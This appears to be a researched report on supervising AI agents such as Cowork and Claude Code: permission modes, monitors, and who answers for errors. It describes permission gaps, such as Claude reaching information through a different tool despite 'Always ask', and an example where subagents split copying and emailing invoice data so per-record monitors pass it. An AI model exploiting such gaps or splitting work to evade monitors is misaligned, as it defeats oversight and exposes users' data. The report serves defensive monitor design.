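Cowork always requires permission to delete files permanently. Auto mode is becoming the default on most plans, while Manual remains the default for large organisations. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening actions by risk as the only approach that claimed both high security and little fatigue, and found no product using it. Auto mode comes close to that approach, but Anthropic warns that the mode's check can miss risky actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises automatic reviewers in commercial agents because users may have little or no control over them.

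When Cowork uses the desktop directly, it asks permission for each application, and users can block applications. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* notes that clicking a link in an approved email program can open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. The "Always ask" setting also has a gap, since Claude may reach the same information through a different tool.

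Anthropic says that users can stop Claude at any point. Closing the laptop doesn't stop Cowork tasks, because they run on Anthropic's servers. Neither guide specifies whether stopping Claude also stops subagents that are already running, so an organisation that depends on this should test it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives users more choice over how closely to follow delegated work. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes options for users who want to stay in every conversation, check back later, or have Claude coordinate a group of workers. When Claude Code uses the desktop, its permission to use an application lasts for the current session. Anthropic says Claude Code also warns users before they approve an application that gives access to a shell, files or system settings. Stopping Claude Code returns control of the desktop to the user.

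### Joining the records for an automated monitor

Since people can't watch everything, builders also use automated monitors, but splitting the agent can hide evidence from those too. Suppose a file subagent copies the invoice rows into report.csv, and a mail subagent sends the file to the auditor. Their records show an ordinary copy and an ordinary email to an approved recipient. Only the manager's record contains the instruction to share only summary totals. A monitor that checks each record separately could reasonably pass all three.

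Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps a joined record of actions and traces where each file came from. If a file z′ is made from sources z₁ to z_k, its recorded ancestry L includes theirs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The monitor keeps report.csv linked to the invoice rows after the agent renames it. A legitimate summary comes from the same rows, so the monitor must also check how the agent made the file. It compares the likely effect of the next action with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when part of the history is missing, instead of treating the action as safe.

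The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in tests. For one agent, blocking the actions the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut the share of harmful actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. The tests didn't cover parallel subagents with separate desktops. To use it there, a builder would have to give all components a shared task identifier and record every file or message that passes between machines. The monitor should get this information from the harness, because a subagent's own account may be mistaken.

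The monitor should also be able to pause the whole system, because a warning sent only to the mail subagent might not stop another component from sending the file.

### Who answers for the result

The components of one agent may come from several companies, as when UiPath pairs GPT-5 with UI-TARS. Magentic-UI can combine tools from several outside servers into one agent and hides the boundaries between the servers. This is convenient for the manager, but a supervisor may not be able to tell whose tool performed an action. Cowork's plugins can similarly bundle connectors and subagents into one package.

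If the wrong invoice total leads to a wrong payment, each supplier could blame another. Logs may not be enough to establish responsibility, because which component is at fault in a run can depend on how the decisive error is defined.

Product documentation leaves much of the supervision to users. Anthropic tells Cowork users to assess how far they trust each outside server or website, and says that "no mode replaces your judgment." The advice is sensible, but the user studies suggest that people often can't exercise such judgment with the information they receive. A click on "Allow" is weak evidence that someone understood and accepted the consequences, especially if a manager changed the plan afterwards.

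Published proposals on delegation mostly aim to keep responsibility traceable. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, treats making an agent's activity legible as a critical practice. The traceable permissions in *Delegation Without Trust* and the shared limits in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* would help show who authorised an action, but none of these proposals specifies which supplier should pay for a mistake.

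The strongest case is for making the organisation that assembles the system answer to the user first. It chooses the components, sets their permissions and decides when to ask for approval, and it is usually the only party that can keep a combined record of what the components did. It can use its contracts to recover costs from a supplier whose component failed. Those contracts should require each supplier to provide its component's inputs and outputs, give notice before changing a model, and stop the component within a fixed time when told to. A user who assembles an agent from separate plugins takes on the same role, usually without the contracts or the records.
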